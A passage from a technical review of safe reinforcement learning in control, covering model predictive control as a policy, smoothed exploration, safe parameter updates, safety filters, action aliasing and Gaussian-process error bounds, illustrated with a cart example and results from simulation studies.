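A single input with a probability of 34 percent has no finite density, so the learner cannot use the policy gradient formula there. The learner also cannot recover d from that input, because every d above 0.04 produces it.

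Gros and Zanon remove the pile-up with an interior-point method, a standard way of solving constrained optimisation problems. It adds a penalty to the objective that grows without limit as the solution approaches a constraint. For the cart at x = 0.4, the smoothed problem is to minimise

½(u + 0.16)² + d·u − τ log(u + 0.2) − τ log(−0.08 − u)

Each logarithm contains the distance to one of the limits, and τ is a small positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. An ordinary solver reduces τ towards zero to approach the exact solution, but Gros and Zanon stop at a positive value.

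| Random number d | Input without smoothing | With τ = 0.0001 | With τ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.200 | −0.199 | −0.194 |
| 0.1 | −0.200 | −0.198 | −0.188 |
| 0 | −0.160 | −0.159 | −0.153 |
| −0.1 | −0.080 | −0.084 | −0.100 |
| −0.2 | −0.080 | −0.081 | −0.087 |

Each d now gives a different input, and every input lies strictly inside the limits. Setting the derivative of the smoothed objective to zero recovers d from u:

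d = −(u + 0.16) + τ/(u + 0.2) − τ/(−0.08 − u)

The density of u is the density of this d multiplied by the rate at which d changes with u. With several inputs, a determinant replaces the rate.

Smoothing also changes the policy slightly. With τ = 0.001 and no random term, the cart applies −0.153 instead of −0.16. A smaller τ reduces this error but brings back the crowding near the limits. The penalty also works only if there is a gap between the limits. At x = 0.5, −0.2 is the only safe input, so the smoothed problem has no solution and the controller would need a stored plan or a backup policy.

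The learner may have to keep τ well above zero if θ can move the constraints. For example, lowering the cart's assumed draught bound from 0.1 to 0.09 would raise the highest input allowed at x = 0.4 from −0.08 to −0.02. An input of −0.05 would then become possible, and the logarithm of its density would jump from minus infinity to a finite value. Gros and Zanon prove that, under certain conditions, the terms of the gradient stay well defined as τ approaches zero if θ affects neither the model nor the constraints. But the learner can then adjust only the cost. Gros and Zanon point out in the second part of their paper that this is enough in theory to reach the optimal policy, even with a wrong model, but the cost function may need many parameters.

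### Parameter updates that agree with the data

An ordinary gradient step could shrink the assumed disturbances, because a smaller safety margin usually lowers the cost. To allow only updates that agree with the recorded transitions, Gros and Zanon rewrite the gradient step as an optimisation problem. With step size α, the learner minimises

½‖θ − θ_old‖² + α∇J · (θ − θ_old)

Without constraints, the solution is the ordinary gradient step, θ_old − α∇J. The safe version also requires that, for every recorded transition, the difference between the observed next state and the model's prediction lie in the assumed disturbance set. The learner may change the model and the disturbance set together, as long as all the recorded transitions still meet this condition.

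Suppose the cart has recorded three transitions, and the learner considers changing the model's coefficient from 1.2 to 1.25.

| State, input and next state | Error with 1.2 | Error with 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, −0.16, 0.41 | 0.090 | 0.070 |
| 0.1, 0, 0.03 | −0.090 | −0.095 |
| 0.5, −0.2, 0.32 | −0.080 | −0.105 |

With a coefficient of 1.2, the learner can lower the draught bound as far as 0.09. With 1.25, the bound must be at least 0.105, so the new model has to improve performance enough to justify the larger safety margin.

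The update takes more computation as the data grows because each transition adds its own conditions. If the disturbance set has four corners, the learner expresses each prediction error as a weighted average of them, which adds four new weights per transition. A batch of 30 runs of 20 steps contains 600 transitions and adds 2,400 weights, so 100 such batches would add 240,000. If the learner can also move the corners, the problem is no longer convex because it multiplies unknown weights by unknown corners, and it becomes harder to solve reliably.

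*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* reduces the data without losing information, but only while the model stays fixed. Instead of full transitions, the learner stores only the prediction errors at the corners of the errors' convex hull. A convex disturbance set that contains these corners also contains every error between them. For each new error, a small linear program tests whether the hull already contains it. For the cart, the learner would store two numbers, the largest and smallest errors.

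The learner loses this saving if it changes the model, because to do so safely it has to keep the full record and recalculate every error. With the coefficient 1.2, the cart's largest and smallest errors come from the first two transitions, so the learner would discard the third. With 1.25, the third has the largest error, and a learner that had discarded it would set the bound at 0.095, which is too low. Adding a constant to the model's prediction is an exception, because it shifts all the errors equally.

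Even a complete record doesn't guarantee that the new disturbance set is correct. If the learner lowered the cart's bound to 0.09 after these three transitions, it would put the edge of the safe state set at 0.55, although the true edge is 0.5. When all draughts up to 0.1 are equally likely, more data soon reduces this error. After 600 transitions, the largest recorded draught would typically be about 0.0998, and the edge would be wrong by less than 0.001. But a rare strong gust may be missing from any finite record.

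When a new error falls outside the disturbance set, the learner enlarges the set at once. The controller may then have no safe plan from its current state. For example, suppose a gust of 0.11 carries the cart from 0.4 to 0.48. The new disturbance bound of 0.11 puts the edge of the safe state set at 0.45, so the cart is already outside it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* softens the state constraints in this situation, with the expectation that safety will return quickly.

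A proposed parameter update can also leave the system with no safe plan from its current state. The learner can skip such an update, take a smaller step, or add the condition that a safe plan must still exist.

### What the simulations showed

Gros and Zanon tested feasible exploration and the safe update on a simulated system with two states and two inputs. The constraint kept the state within a circle of radius 1, and each run started on the circle. The controller planned ten steps ahead and allowed for four extreme disturbances, each shifting both states by plus or minus 0.1. After every 30 runs of 20 steps each, the learner updated the 26 parameters that defined the cost targets, the model, the feedback rule and the disturbance set.

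The true system was meant to turn the state by 22 degrees per step, while the initial model turned it by 20. The state also shrank by 5 percent per step in one case and grew by 5 percent in the other. The matrix in the paper lacks the minus sign that a rotation requires, so as written, even the "stable" system would be unstable.

With the sign restored, the model's initial error at the edge of the circle was about 0.06 even with no input, while the random disturbance never exceeded 0.005. The assumed disturbances of 0.1 therefore mostly covered model error, which left the learner plenty of room to improve.

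Gros and Zanon's graphs show the cost J falling over the updates in both cases, as the trajectories moved closer to the target. The researchers write that this happened without jeopardising safety, but they give no figures for the improvement or the number of violations. The unstable system needed a smaller step size, 0.01 instead of 0.05, because learning was more sensitive to noise.

The learner mostly adapted the model and the disturbance set, and barely changed the feedback rule. One corner of the disturbance set was forcing the controller to stay furthest from the constraint. The learner moved that corner inward, while the data condition kept all the recorded errors inside the set.

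The tuned model did not converge to the true dynamics, because the learner was minimising cost rather than prediction error. A wrong model can still produce a good policy. If the cart's controller used a model in which the motor was twice as strong, it would minimise (1.2x + 2u)² + 2u², and the solution would still be u = −0.4x. But the wrong model would need a much larger disturbance set to account for the data, since its prediction could be off by 0.3 when the motor pushes at full strength. For this reason, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* suggests keeping a fixed model for the safety constraints and using separate, adjustable models to predict cost.

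These simulations are weak evidence that exploration is safe. The random term had a standard deviation of only about 0.03, and with the paper's cost function it would typically have moved each input by 0.003 or less. The planning problem also had no terminal set, so its constraints covered only the next ten steps.

The second part of the paper repeats the experiment with a deterministic policy, which uses the random term only to explore. The controller solves the planning problem twice per step, once without the random term to find the policy's input and once with it. The learner also has to correct for the way the constraints distort exploration, but it needs second derivatives with respect to only the two random numbers in d, rather than all 26 parameters. The deterministic version took less computation overall in these simulations.

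*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* tested the update on two other simulated systems. In the first, the controller made a position and a velocity follow a moving target, without exploration. The true disturbance set had eight sides, and the learner approximated it with a four-sided set. When the target approached the position limit of 1, the learner reshaped the approximation to fit the true set more closely on the side that affected that limit, which let the controller plan about 0.019 closer to it.

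The other was an industrial evaporator whose cheapest steady operating point lay exactly on the lower limit for product concentration. The disturbance set grew over 10,000 steps of Q-learning, but it fitted better on the side that affected the cost. This set and a new feedback rule together let the learner move the terminal set closer to the cheapest operating point.

### Reserving room for exploration

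When the best input lies on a limit, the controller can explore in only one direction, which biases the gradient. *Bias Correction in Deterministic Policy Gradient Using Robust MPC* (Bahari Kordabad, Nejatbakhsh Esfahani and Gros, 2021) avoids this bias by tightening the constraints in the planning problem. This moves the policy away from the limit and leaves a ball of feasible inputs around the policy's input, so the controller can explore equally in all directions.

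A fixed radius would sometimes make the problem impossible to solve, so the optimiser also chooses the radius, up to a maximum, with a reward in the objective for larger values. At x = 0.4, the cart's policy of −0.16 leaves a radius of 0.04. To get a radius of 0.05, the optimiser would move the policy to −0.15. The largest possible radius at x = 0.4 is 0.06, around −0.14. At x = 0.5, the radius is zero.

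For nonlinear constraints, Bahari Kordabad and colleagues calculate the tightening from a linear approximation, so some inputs in the ball may still be unsafe. The controller projects these onto the feasible set, and the correction shrinks with the square of the radius. They demonstrated the method on two simulated systems with one state each. In one of them, the only feasible input at the edge of the permitted states was zero, so the radius had to shrink to zero there.

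### Later uses of MPC as a policy

*Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Uncertain Polytopic LPV Systems based on MHE-MPC* (2022) extends the approach to systems whose coefficients vary over time, although they are fixed in the controller's model. An estimator supplies the current state and the varying parameters. According to *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025), the theory also covers stochastic MPC and problems with whole-number decisions, such as switching a machine on or off.

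Learning can be unsafe even with an MPC policy. *Learning safety in model-based Reinforcement Learning using MPC and Gaussian Processes* (2022) warns that ordinary parameter updates may eventually produce a safe policy but don't guarantee safety during learning. It uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that estimate the uncertainty of their predictions, to learn about safety from data.

*From Shadow to Light* (2025) describes a form of Q-learning that follows the MPC policy with occasional random exploratory moves. If the controller adds such a move after solving the planning problem, the constraints no longer cover the input it applies. *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) mentions methods that instead use MPC to plan feasible trajectories through regions of high uncertainty, so that each run produces more useful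 data.

The same paper lists the computation needed for online optimisation as a drawback of using MPC as the policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control* (2021) avoids this computation after training by keeping the policy separate from the MPC. During training, an MPC "safety guide" corrects potentially unsafe actions, and the policy learns to avoid them through a penalty. Under the paper's assumptions, the optimal policy is then provably safe on its own, so the designer can remove the guide. Feasible exploration uses the planning problem itself as the policy, so the controller has to keep solving it at every step.

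## How restricted exploration changes what is learned

A learner finds out how the input affects the cost by trying inputs around its current policy. When every input has to be safe, these trials scatter unevenly around the policy and more widely in some states than in others, contrary to what standard methods assume.

Suppose the cart's learner adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the policy u = −0.4x, and a filter replaces each unsafe proposal with the nearest safe input. At x = 0.4, the filter moves 56 percent of the proposals to a limit. The policy's input there is closer to the lower limit than to the upper one, so the filter cuts off more exploration below it than above. As a result, the applied input is on average 0.011 higher than the policy's.

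| State x | Exploration allowed | Mean exploration | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0 | 0.096 |
| 0.4 | −0.04 to 0.08 | 0.011 | 0.049 |
| 0.49 | −0.004 to 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | none | 0 | 0 |

At x = 0.5 the cart always applies −0.2, so the learner cannot determine from data collected in that state what another input would do.

### Correcting for the shift and the smaller spread

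Gros and Zanon derive a correction for deterministic policies. It uses the advantage A(x, u) = Q(x, u) − V(x), which is the extra cost of applying u once and then returning to the policy. The policy gradient is the average, over the states visited, of

(gradient of the policy's input with respect to θ) × (slope of A at the policy's input)

The advantage is zero at the policy's own input, so only exploration can reveal its slope. In a single state, the learner can estimate the slope by fitting a straight line through zero to the observed values of Q − V. But V is itself an estimate. If it is too high by b, every observation is too low by b, and the line tilts to compensate. With e as the exploration,

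estimated slope = true slope − b × (mean of e) / (mean of e²)

If exploration were scattered evenly, its mean would be zero and the error in V would cancel. For the cart at x = 0.4, the ratio of the two means is 4.3, so an error of 0.01 in V lowers the estimated slope by 0.043. If the true slope is 0.03, the estimate is −0.013, and the learner raises the input when it should lower it.

Gros and Zanon therefore fit the advantage with

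A(x, u) ≈ wᵀ ∇π M (e − c)

Here ∇π is the gradient of the policy's input with respect to θ, and w contains the weights that the fit adjusts. The vector c approximates the mean of the exploration. Up to a scale factor, the matrix M is the inverse of the exploration's covariance matrix, which describes how widely the inputs vary and how they vary together. The standard method sets c to zero and M to the identity matrix.

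To see why this works, take the condition that any least-squares fit satisfies: the average of ∇π M (e − c) times the remaining error is zero. For small exploration, Q is approximately V plus the true slope times e. The remaining error then has two main parts, the error in V and the error in the slope. The error in V multiplies the mean of e − c, which is zero if c is right. The error in the slope multiplies M times the covariance of e, and the two cancel up to the scale factor. What remains is

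average of ∇π × (true slope − fitted slope) = 0

so the fitted slopes give the correct policy gradient, even if they are wrong in individual states.

Without M, the average would weight each state by the variance of exploration there. For the cart, x = 0 would count almost four times as much as x = 0.4 and about 260 times as much as x = 0.49. States near the edge of the safe set would have little effect on learning.

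Estimating c and M by sampling would require solving the planning problem many times in each state. Gros and Zanon calculate them from derivatives instead, using the smoothed problem that generates the exploratory inputs. If g(d) is the input this problem returns for the random number d, and d has standard deviation s, then for a single input

c = ½ s² g″(0) and M = 1 / g′(0)²

The printed formula for c omits the factor corresponding to s², although the proof includes it. In the simulation this factor is 0.001, so the printed formula would make c a thousand times too large.

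The formulas are accurate only when exploration is small. For the cart at x = 0.4, with the smoothing parameter τ at 0.001, g′(0) is −0.61 and g″(0) is 3.1. The formula gives a mean of 0.0006 when s is 0.02, which is about right, but when s is 0.1 it gives 0.016 and the actual mean is 0.006. Gros and Zanon do not establish how large the error in the policy gradient is when a learner omits the corrections.

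### Parameters that move an active constraint

The correction fails for parameters that move a constraint on which the policy's input already lies. In an example by Gros and Zanon, the policy picks the point closest to (θ₁, θ₂) inside a circle with squared radius θ₃. If the target is outside the circle, the policy's input lies on the circle, and small random terms move it only along the circle. Changing θ₁ or θ₂ also moves the input along the circle, so exploration provides the information needed to adjust them. Changing θ₃ moves the input inward or outward, and the estimated gradient for θ₃ can be wrong because there is no exploration in those directions.

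The same can happen to the cart. Suppose the controller's objective at x = 0.4 favours an input of −0.05. The controller applies the limit, −0.08, instead, and a random term d below 0.03 does not change the applied input. The limit depends on the assumed bound on the draught, which the learner can adjust, but the data do not show how the cost would change if the limit moved.

This problem does not arise if the learner adjusts only the objective, or if τ stays above zero, because the smoothed input can still move in every direction. A smaller τ may also require a smaller random term to keep the correction valid.

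### Projection can miss the best safe input

In Q-learning, the obvious way to add a filter is to find the input with the lowest estimated cost and project it onto the safe set. Gros and colleagues show that the result can be suboptimal even if Q is exactly right for every safe input. Consider a system with two inputs, the constraint u₁ ≤ 1, and in some state the cost

Q = (u₁ − 2)² + (u₁ − 2)u₂ + u₂²

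The lowest cost is zero at (2, 0), which is unsafe. The nearest safe input is (1, 0), with a cost of 1. But the best safe input is (1, 0.5), with a cost of 0.75.

Projection misses the best safe input because the middle term links the two inputs. When the constraint reduces u₁ by 1, the best u₂ rises by 0.5, but projection leaves u₂ unchanged. With a single input and a convex cost, as in the cart's simple objective, the nearest safe input is also the best.

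Gros and colleagues recommend minimising Q directly over the safe inputs. They prove that this gives the best safe policy if Q is correct for every safe state and input pair. Restricting the minimisation also avoids relying on Q where the learner has no data. A safe learner never applies an unsafe input, so its estimates for those inputs are extrapolations, and the unrestricted minimum could be almost anywhere.

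When the learner updates Q, it must also consider only safe inputs at the next step. SARSA, a variant of Q-learning that uses the next input the controller actually applies, does this automatically.

### Policy gradients through a projection

A policy gradient method can learn to compensate for the projection if its gradient accounts for it. For a deterministic policy, Gros and colleagues replace ∇π with ∇π P, where the matrix P removes the directions that active constraints block. If the constraints are flat, P = NNᵀ, where the columns of N are perpendicular unit vectors along which the input can still move. Curved constraints add a term for the curvature.

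In the example with two inputs, P keeps changes in u₂ and discards changes in u₁. Suppose increasing a single parameter θ raises the proposed u₁ and lowers the proposed u₂ by the same amount. The proposed input starts at (2, 0) and the applied input at (1, 0), where the slopes of Q are −2 for u₁ and −1 for u₂. If the gradient calculation leaves out P, the gradient with respect to θ is −2 + 1 = −1, so the learner increases θ. Increasing θ by 0.1 changes the applied input to (1, −0.1) and raises the cost from 1 to 1.11. If the calculation includes P, the gradient is +1, so the learner decreases θ. Decreasing θ by 0.1 changes the applied input to (1, 0.1) and lowers the cost from 1 to 0.91.

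For a random policy, the correction is simpler. The learner calculates the probability density at its own proposal but uses the advantage of the input that the filter applied:

gradient of J = average of (gradient of log π(proposal | x)) × A(x, applied input)

This avoids using the density of the applied input, which does not exist at the limits of the safe set. For the cart at x = 0.4, suppose the cost rises by k per unit of input. Shifting the centre of the noise changes the applied input only in the 44 percent of draws that are already safe, so the true gradient is 0.44k, which matches the formula. A learner that mistakenly evaluated the density at the applied input would get only 0.24k.

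*FAITH* (2026) describes a training method of this kind. The method updates the policy using the probabilities of the proposals and the returns from the filtered runs. The reward has no safety term.

Gros and colleagues extend both corrections to filters based on robust MPC, whose objective may also include a term for the backup plan. For a random policy, the simple formula still holds if that term does not depend on θ. The multi-step filter of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues does not meet this condition, because it compares its plan with the inputs the learned policy would propose later.

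### Action aliasing

Even a correct gradient may not improve the policy when the filter overrides its proposals. Suppose the cart's deterministic policy proposes +0.1 at x = 0.4, where the best input is −0.16, and the filter applies −0.08 instead. If the policy proposed 0.09 or 0.11, the filter would still apply −0.08 and the cost would be the same. The true gradient is therefore zero, so the learner does not correct the proposal, even though it is far from the best input.

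Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). At x = 0.4, it affects every proposal from −0.08 to 0.2, which is 70 percent of the motor's range. With several inputs, all proposals on a line perpendicular to a flat limit lead to the same applied input. At a corner where two limits meet, all proposals within a wedge lead to the same applied input.

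In actor-critic learning, one network, the actor, represents the policy, and another, the critic, estimates the value of states or inputs. A filter can be included as part of the environment, in which case the learner treats it as an unknown property of the machine. It can also be part of the policy, and the learner then differentiates through the filter's projection.

| | Filter in the environment | Filter in the policy |
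|---|---|---|
| The critic evaluates | the proposed input | the applied input |
| Effect of aliasing | the critic's estimate is flat across aliased proposals | the projection's derivative is zero in blocked directions |
| Change to the learning algorithm | none | derivatives of the projection |

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable performance is the same whether the learner treats the filter as part of the policy or as part of the environment. In both cases, the policy proposes an action, the filter projects it, and the machine responds to the result.

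Even the learning updates are identical if the policy is random and the critic estimates only the value of each state, because the critic does not use the input. Random policies can also eventually escape an aliased region. If the cart's policy proposes inputs with a mean of +0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, about 3.6 percent of its proposals at x = 0.4 are below −0.08 and show that lower inputs have a lower cost.

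With a deterministic policy, Markgraf and colleagues expect aliasing to do more harm when the filter is in the policy than when it is in the environment. The zero derivative in the policy version comes from the geometry of the projection, so it is always exact. In the environment version, the critic is completely flat only if it is perfect, and a neural network's estimate usually has some error. The remaining slope may be enough to move the policy.

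*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if aliasing covers much of the input range early in training, a flat critic may give the actor no gradient and stall the run. It also warns against training the critic on applied inputs and then having the actor optimise it over proposals, because the actor would rely on estimates for inputs that never appeared in the critic's training data.

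Aliasing is more severe when a filter switches to a fixed backup instead of projecting the proposed input. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out that switching makes the applied input independent of the policy whenever the filter intervenes. With projection, the proposal can still influence the applied input in the directions that the constraints leave open.

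### Penalties for intervention

The usual remedy is to penalize the learner for each correction, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did with the drone. If the filter is in the environment, the learner subtracts the squared correction, multiplied by a weight w, from the reward. For the cart's proposal of +0.1 at x = 0.4, the correction is 0.18. With w = 1, the penalty is 0.0324 and falls at a rate of 0.36 as the proposal moves towards the safe inputs, so the gradient is no longer zero.

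In principle, the penalty on corrections doesn't change the best achievable performance, because a policy can propose the corrected inputs itself and get the same results without being penalized. In practice, a policy with random noise is still penalized whenever its best input is near a limit, so a large penalty weight can drive it away from that limit and worsen its performance on the task.

When the filter is part of the policy, a reward penalty is not enough, because the learner still multiplies the critic's slope by the projection's derivative, which is zero. Researchers instead add the squared correction to the loss that trains the policy. This moves an unsafe proposal towards the safe set, but it has no effect once the proposal reaches the set's boundary, even if the best input is further inside. It also doesn't account for corrections at later steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with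 Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses a similar term, which it calls an anticipation loss.

Markgraf and colleagues propose training a second critic that estimates the discounted sum of all future penalties for a proposed action. The policy then follows the difference between the two critics' gradients. Because the penalty critic evaluates the proposed action itself, its gradient does not pass through the projection. This gradient can also lead the policy into the interior of the safe set if that avoids later corrections.

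They tested these remedies on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point past obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table gives the average return for TD3, a method with a deterministic policy. Values closer to zero are better. For each remedy, the table shows the result with the best of four penalty weights between 0.1 and 2.

| Task | Environment | Environment, reward penalty | Policy | Policy, loss term | Policy, penalty critic |
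|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, placing the filter in the policy gave much worse results on three of the four tasks, partly because several training runs never converged. Either remedy improved the results on every task. The loss term did best when there were obstacles to avoid, where the best safe input usually lies on a limit. The penalty critic did better on the other tasks, where the best input is often strictly inside the limits.

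The comparison somewhat favours the remedies, because each remedy had four chances to do well and each unmodified version had only one. Results also varied widely. In the obstacle task, the standard deviation of the returns was around 20, which is larger than most of the differences between methods.

Differentiating through the projection slowed training. Training with the unmodified filter in the policy took 3.6 times as long as with the filter in the environment for the obstacle task, and about 12 times as long for the quadrotor and the building. This may matter little for a machine that learns from slow physical trials, but it makes large simulated experiments take much longer.

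The right penalty weight depended strongly on the task. For the quadrotor with the filter in the environment, raising the weight to 2 reduced interventions per run from 194 to 46 and improved the return. For the pendulum, the same change lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5.

Experiments with A2C, which uses a random policy, confirmed that the two placements are equivalent. The pendulum's return was −177 without a penalty, −25 with a reward penalty weight of 0.5, and −156 with a weight of 2. In the obstacle task, a weight of 2 lowered the return from −19 to −56 and raised the number of interventions from 57 to 100 per run, although a penalty should have the opposite effect.

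Another approach is to learn only from the inputs the machine received. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) argues that aliasing makes actor-critic methods overvalue unsafe proposals, because the filter hides their consequences. Its method trains the policy to imitate the safe inputs that were applied, giving more weight to those that led to better results, so the critic never has to evaluate an untested proposal.

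### When filtering does not reduce performance

Despite these difficulties, Oh and colleagues prove that filtering does not inherently lead to a worse policy. Their theorem assumes a perfect filter, which always returns a safe input and leaves every safe proposal unchanged. With such a filter, if a policy's performance in the filtered system is within ε of the optimum, then the same policy, running with the same filter, is within ε of the best policy that never fails.

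The proof compares the equations that define the best achievable value in each state. For the cart at x = 0.4, the filtered learner chooses among all proposals from −0.2 to 0.2, and the filter turns each one into an input from −0.2 to −0.08. The learner can still apply every input in that smaller range, because the filter passes it unchanged. Choosing the best proposal therefore amounts to choosing the best safe input. This is true in every state, so both problems have the same optimal values.

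The theorem assumes that every run starts in the safe state set, that rewards are bounded and future rewards discounted, and that the system, the rewards and the filter do not change over time. The convergence result also requires a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind. The algorithm's usual conditions, such as trying enough combinations of state and input, must still hold with the filter in place.

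Action aliasing is consistent with the theorem, because it affects how easily a learner finds the optimum but leaves the optimum unchanged. Suppose the cart's learner chooses from 41 proposals between −0.2 and 0.2, spaced 0.01 apart, and keeps a table of their values. At x = 0.4, the filter turns 29 of them into −0.08, so those 29 have the same value. The learner still eventually finds that −0.16 is best, because it tries all 41. A deterministic policy that follows only the local gradient can stay at +0.1 indefinitely, but it does not meet the theorem's condition for convergence.

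The theorem is also consistent with the example in which projection gave a cost of 1 instead of 0.75. The higher cost occurs when the learner minimises Q without accounting for the filter and then projects the result. If it learns the value of each proposal with the filter in place, it can discover that proposing (1, 0.5) gives a cost of 0.75.

The assumption of a perfect filter is harder to satisfy. A ten-step predictive filter for the cart allows inputs only up to −0.138 at x = 0.4. If the best safe input there were −0.10, a learner behind that filter could never apply it. By the same argument as in the proof, a fixed filter that passes every input in a smaller safe set preserves the best performance available within that set. The argument does not directly cover a filter that follows a stored plan when planning fails, because that filter's output depends on past steps as well as the present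 state. A filter whose model improves during training also changes the problem while the learner is solving it.

Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on a simulated two-wheeled car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of safe reinforcement learning tasks. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or a wall. In the other, it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a walled area. One filter simulated each proposed action, then up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy, and accepted the action if the car could stop. It allowed no violations across five training runs per task. A faster filter using a learned estimate of safety allowed some, but fewer than either unfiltered method.

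Both filtered learners matched or exceeded the unfiltered ones in final performance. On the circle task, the learner with the simulating filter improved much faster and ended with a higher return. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter kept it from spending time on fast driving that ended at the wall. On the goal task, where the car could often avoid the obstacles anyway, the filter had little effect on learning speed.

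Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense, so these results show that approximate filters can be permissive enough for two particular tasks. The violation counts cover only the driving policy's training, which took 100,000 to 150,000 steps. Training the fallback policy took another two million steps in the simulator.

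## Checking actions with a learned model

The cart's designer knew that the draught never exceeds 0.1. A controller that learns its model has to derive such a bound from measurements, but a finite number of measurements can't rule out a large error in a state the system has never visited. A learned bound therefore always needs an assumption about how the system behaves in states it hasn't visited.

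### Error bounds from Gaussian processes

Koller and colleagues split the next state into two parts:

next state = h(x, u) + g(x, u)

The function h is a prior model, such as simplified physics, and g is its unknown error. They learn g with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The designer chooses a kernel k(z, z′), which specifies how closely the values of g at two points are related, where a point z combines a state and an input. After measuring the errors y at several points, the controller predicts g at a new point with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

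μ(z) = kᵀ(K + λ²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − kᵀ(K + λ²I)⁻¹ k

Here the vector k compares z with each measured point, the matrix K compares the measured points with each other, and λ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise. The error bound is a multiple of σ:

|g(z) − μ(z)| ≤ βσ(z)

Suppose the air around the cart is calm, but a stiff hinge adds an unknown amount g(x) to the next state, which depends only on the lean x. The designer gives g a standard deviation of 0.05 and assumes it changes smoothly over distances of about 0.3. With β = 2, the bound before any measurement is 0.1, the same as for the draught. A precise measurement that finds g = 0 at one lean reduces the bound nearby. The table shows the bound at x = 0.4 and the highest input there that is certain to keep the next state within 0.5.

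| Lean where g was measured | Error bound at x = 0.4 | Highest input certified at x = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No measurement | 0.100 | −0.080 |
| 0 | 0.091 | −0.071 |
| 0.3 | 0.032 | −0.012 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.020 |

The improvement depends on the assumed smoothness. If the hinge sticks abruptly beyond 0.35, a measurement at 0.3 provides no information about 0.4, but the formula still lowers the bound to 0.032. If g(0.4) were really 0.1, the certified input of −0.012 would take the cart to 0.568, from which it might not recover.

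Koller and colleagues state the assumption precisely. The error g must belong to the class of functions that the kernel can generate, and its norm, a measure of its complexity, must not exceed a known number B. If the measurement noise also has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the bound holds for all states and inputs at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, when

β = B + 4λ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

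The quantity γ is the most information the measurements could give about g. The designer has to supply both the kernel and B. More data reduce σ, but the designer can't use them to prove that B was large enough.

### Why the ellipsoids grow with the horizon

The bound applies to one known state and input. After the first planned step, the state is known only to lie somewhere in an ellipsoid, so the controller has to predict where every state in that ellipsoid could lead.

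To build the next ellipsoid, Koller and colleagues move the current one with a linear approximation of the prior model, add the error bound βσ at its centre, and add an allowance for the other points in the ellipsoid, where g may differ from its value at the centre. If l is the largest distance from the centre and L limits how quickly g can change, this difference is at most L·l. The linear approximation adds another error, proportional to l².

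For the cart with the stiff hinge, suppose that the error bound at the centre is 0.03 at every planned step and that feedback of −0.4 corrects deviations. An ellipsoid in one dimension is an interval, and its half-width r becomes

0.8r + 0.03 + L·r

| Steps ahead | Half-width if g is constant, L = 0 | Half-width if L = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.101 | 0.183 |
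| 10 | 0.134 | 0.478 |

With L = 0, the feedback shrinks earlier deviations and the interval's half-width never exceeds 0.15. With L = 0.3, the hinge could amplify deviations faster than the feedback removes them, and after ten steps the interval is almost as wide as the safe set.

Two other effects add to the growth. A longer plan often leads further from the data, where σ is larger. In systems with several states, the errors form a box, which the method encloses in an ellipsoid. With four states this doubles the box's half-widths, and adding ellipsoids enlarges them again.

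A second version of the method also uses the slope of the learned mean μ. If the data show that g falls by 0.3 per unit of lean near the planned state, the hinge helps the feedback, and deviations shrink by half at each step. This version is more practical because it needs smoothness limits only for h, μ and σ, which the controller already has, whereas the first version needs one for the unknown g.

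Koller and colleagues prove that their controller, SafeMPC, satisfies the constraints at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes that the error bound is valid, that the smoothness limits are correct, and that the system starts in a known region from which a backup controller can keep it safe. It also assumes that the system has no random disturbances and that its current state is known exactly. The 2018 version required the known region to be invariant, but the 2019 proof only requires that the backup controller never violates the constraints after starting there.

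### What SafeMPC did in simulation

In the pendulum experiment, the prior model ignored friction and understated the mass, and the controller started with 25 measurements from the known safe region. Koller and colleagues scored exploration by how much information the measurements contained about g. Four-step plans kept their advantage both when the experimenters could reset the pendulum to any state and when it ran continuously for 200 steps. In the continuous runs, three-step plans were about as good as four-step plans after 50 steps but fell behind later, when the more accurate model made longer plans useful.

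Exploration improved further when the controller made two plans at once: the safe return plan, and a second plan to find informative states without having to return. The two plans had to share only their first input. This lets a controller plan far ahead for performance while keeping the safety plan short. A racing driver, for example, needs to look further ahead to choose the best line through a bend than to plan an emergency stop.

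In the second experiment, a reinforcement learning task, a cart had to carry an upright pole from position −2 to 2.6 without passing the end of the rail at 3 or letting the pole hit the floor. Koller and colleagues ran eight episodes of 50 steps and repeated this six times, for a total of 48 episodes per setting. They compared SafeMPC, using a two-step safety plan, to a controller that had only the performance plan and approximate constraints.

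| Steps in the performance plan | Failures without a safety plan | Failures with SafeMPC | Final cost without a safety plan | Final cost with SafeMPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

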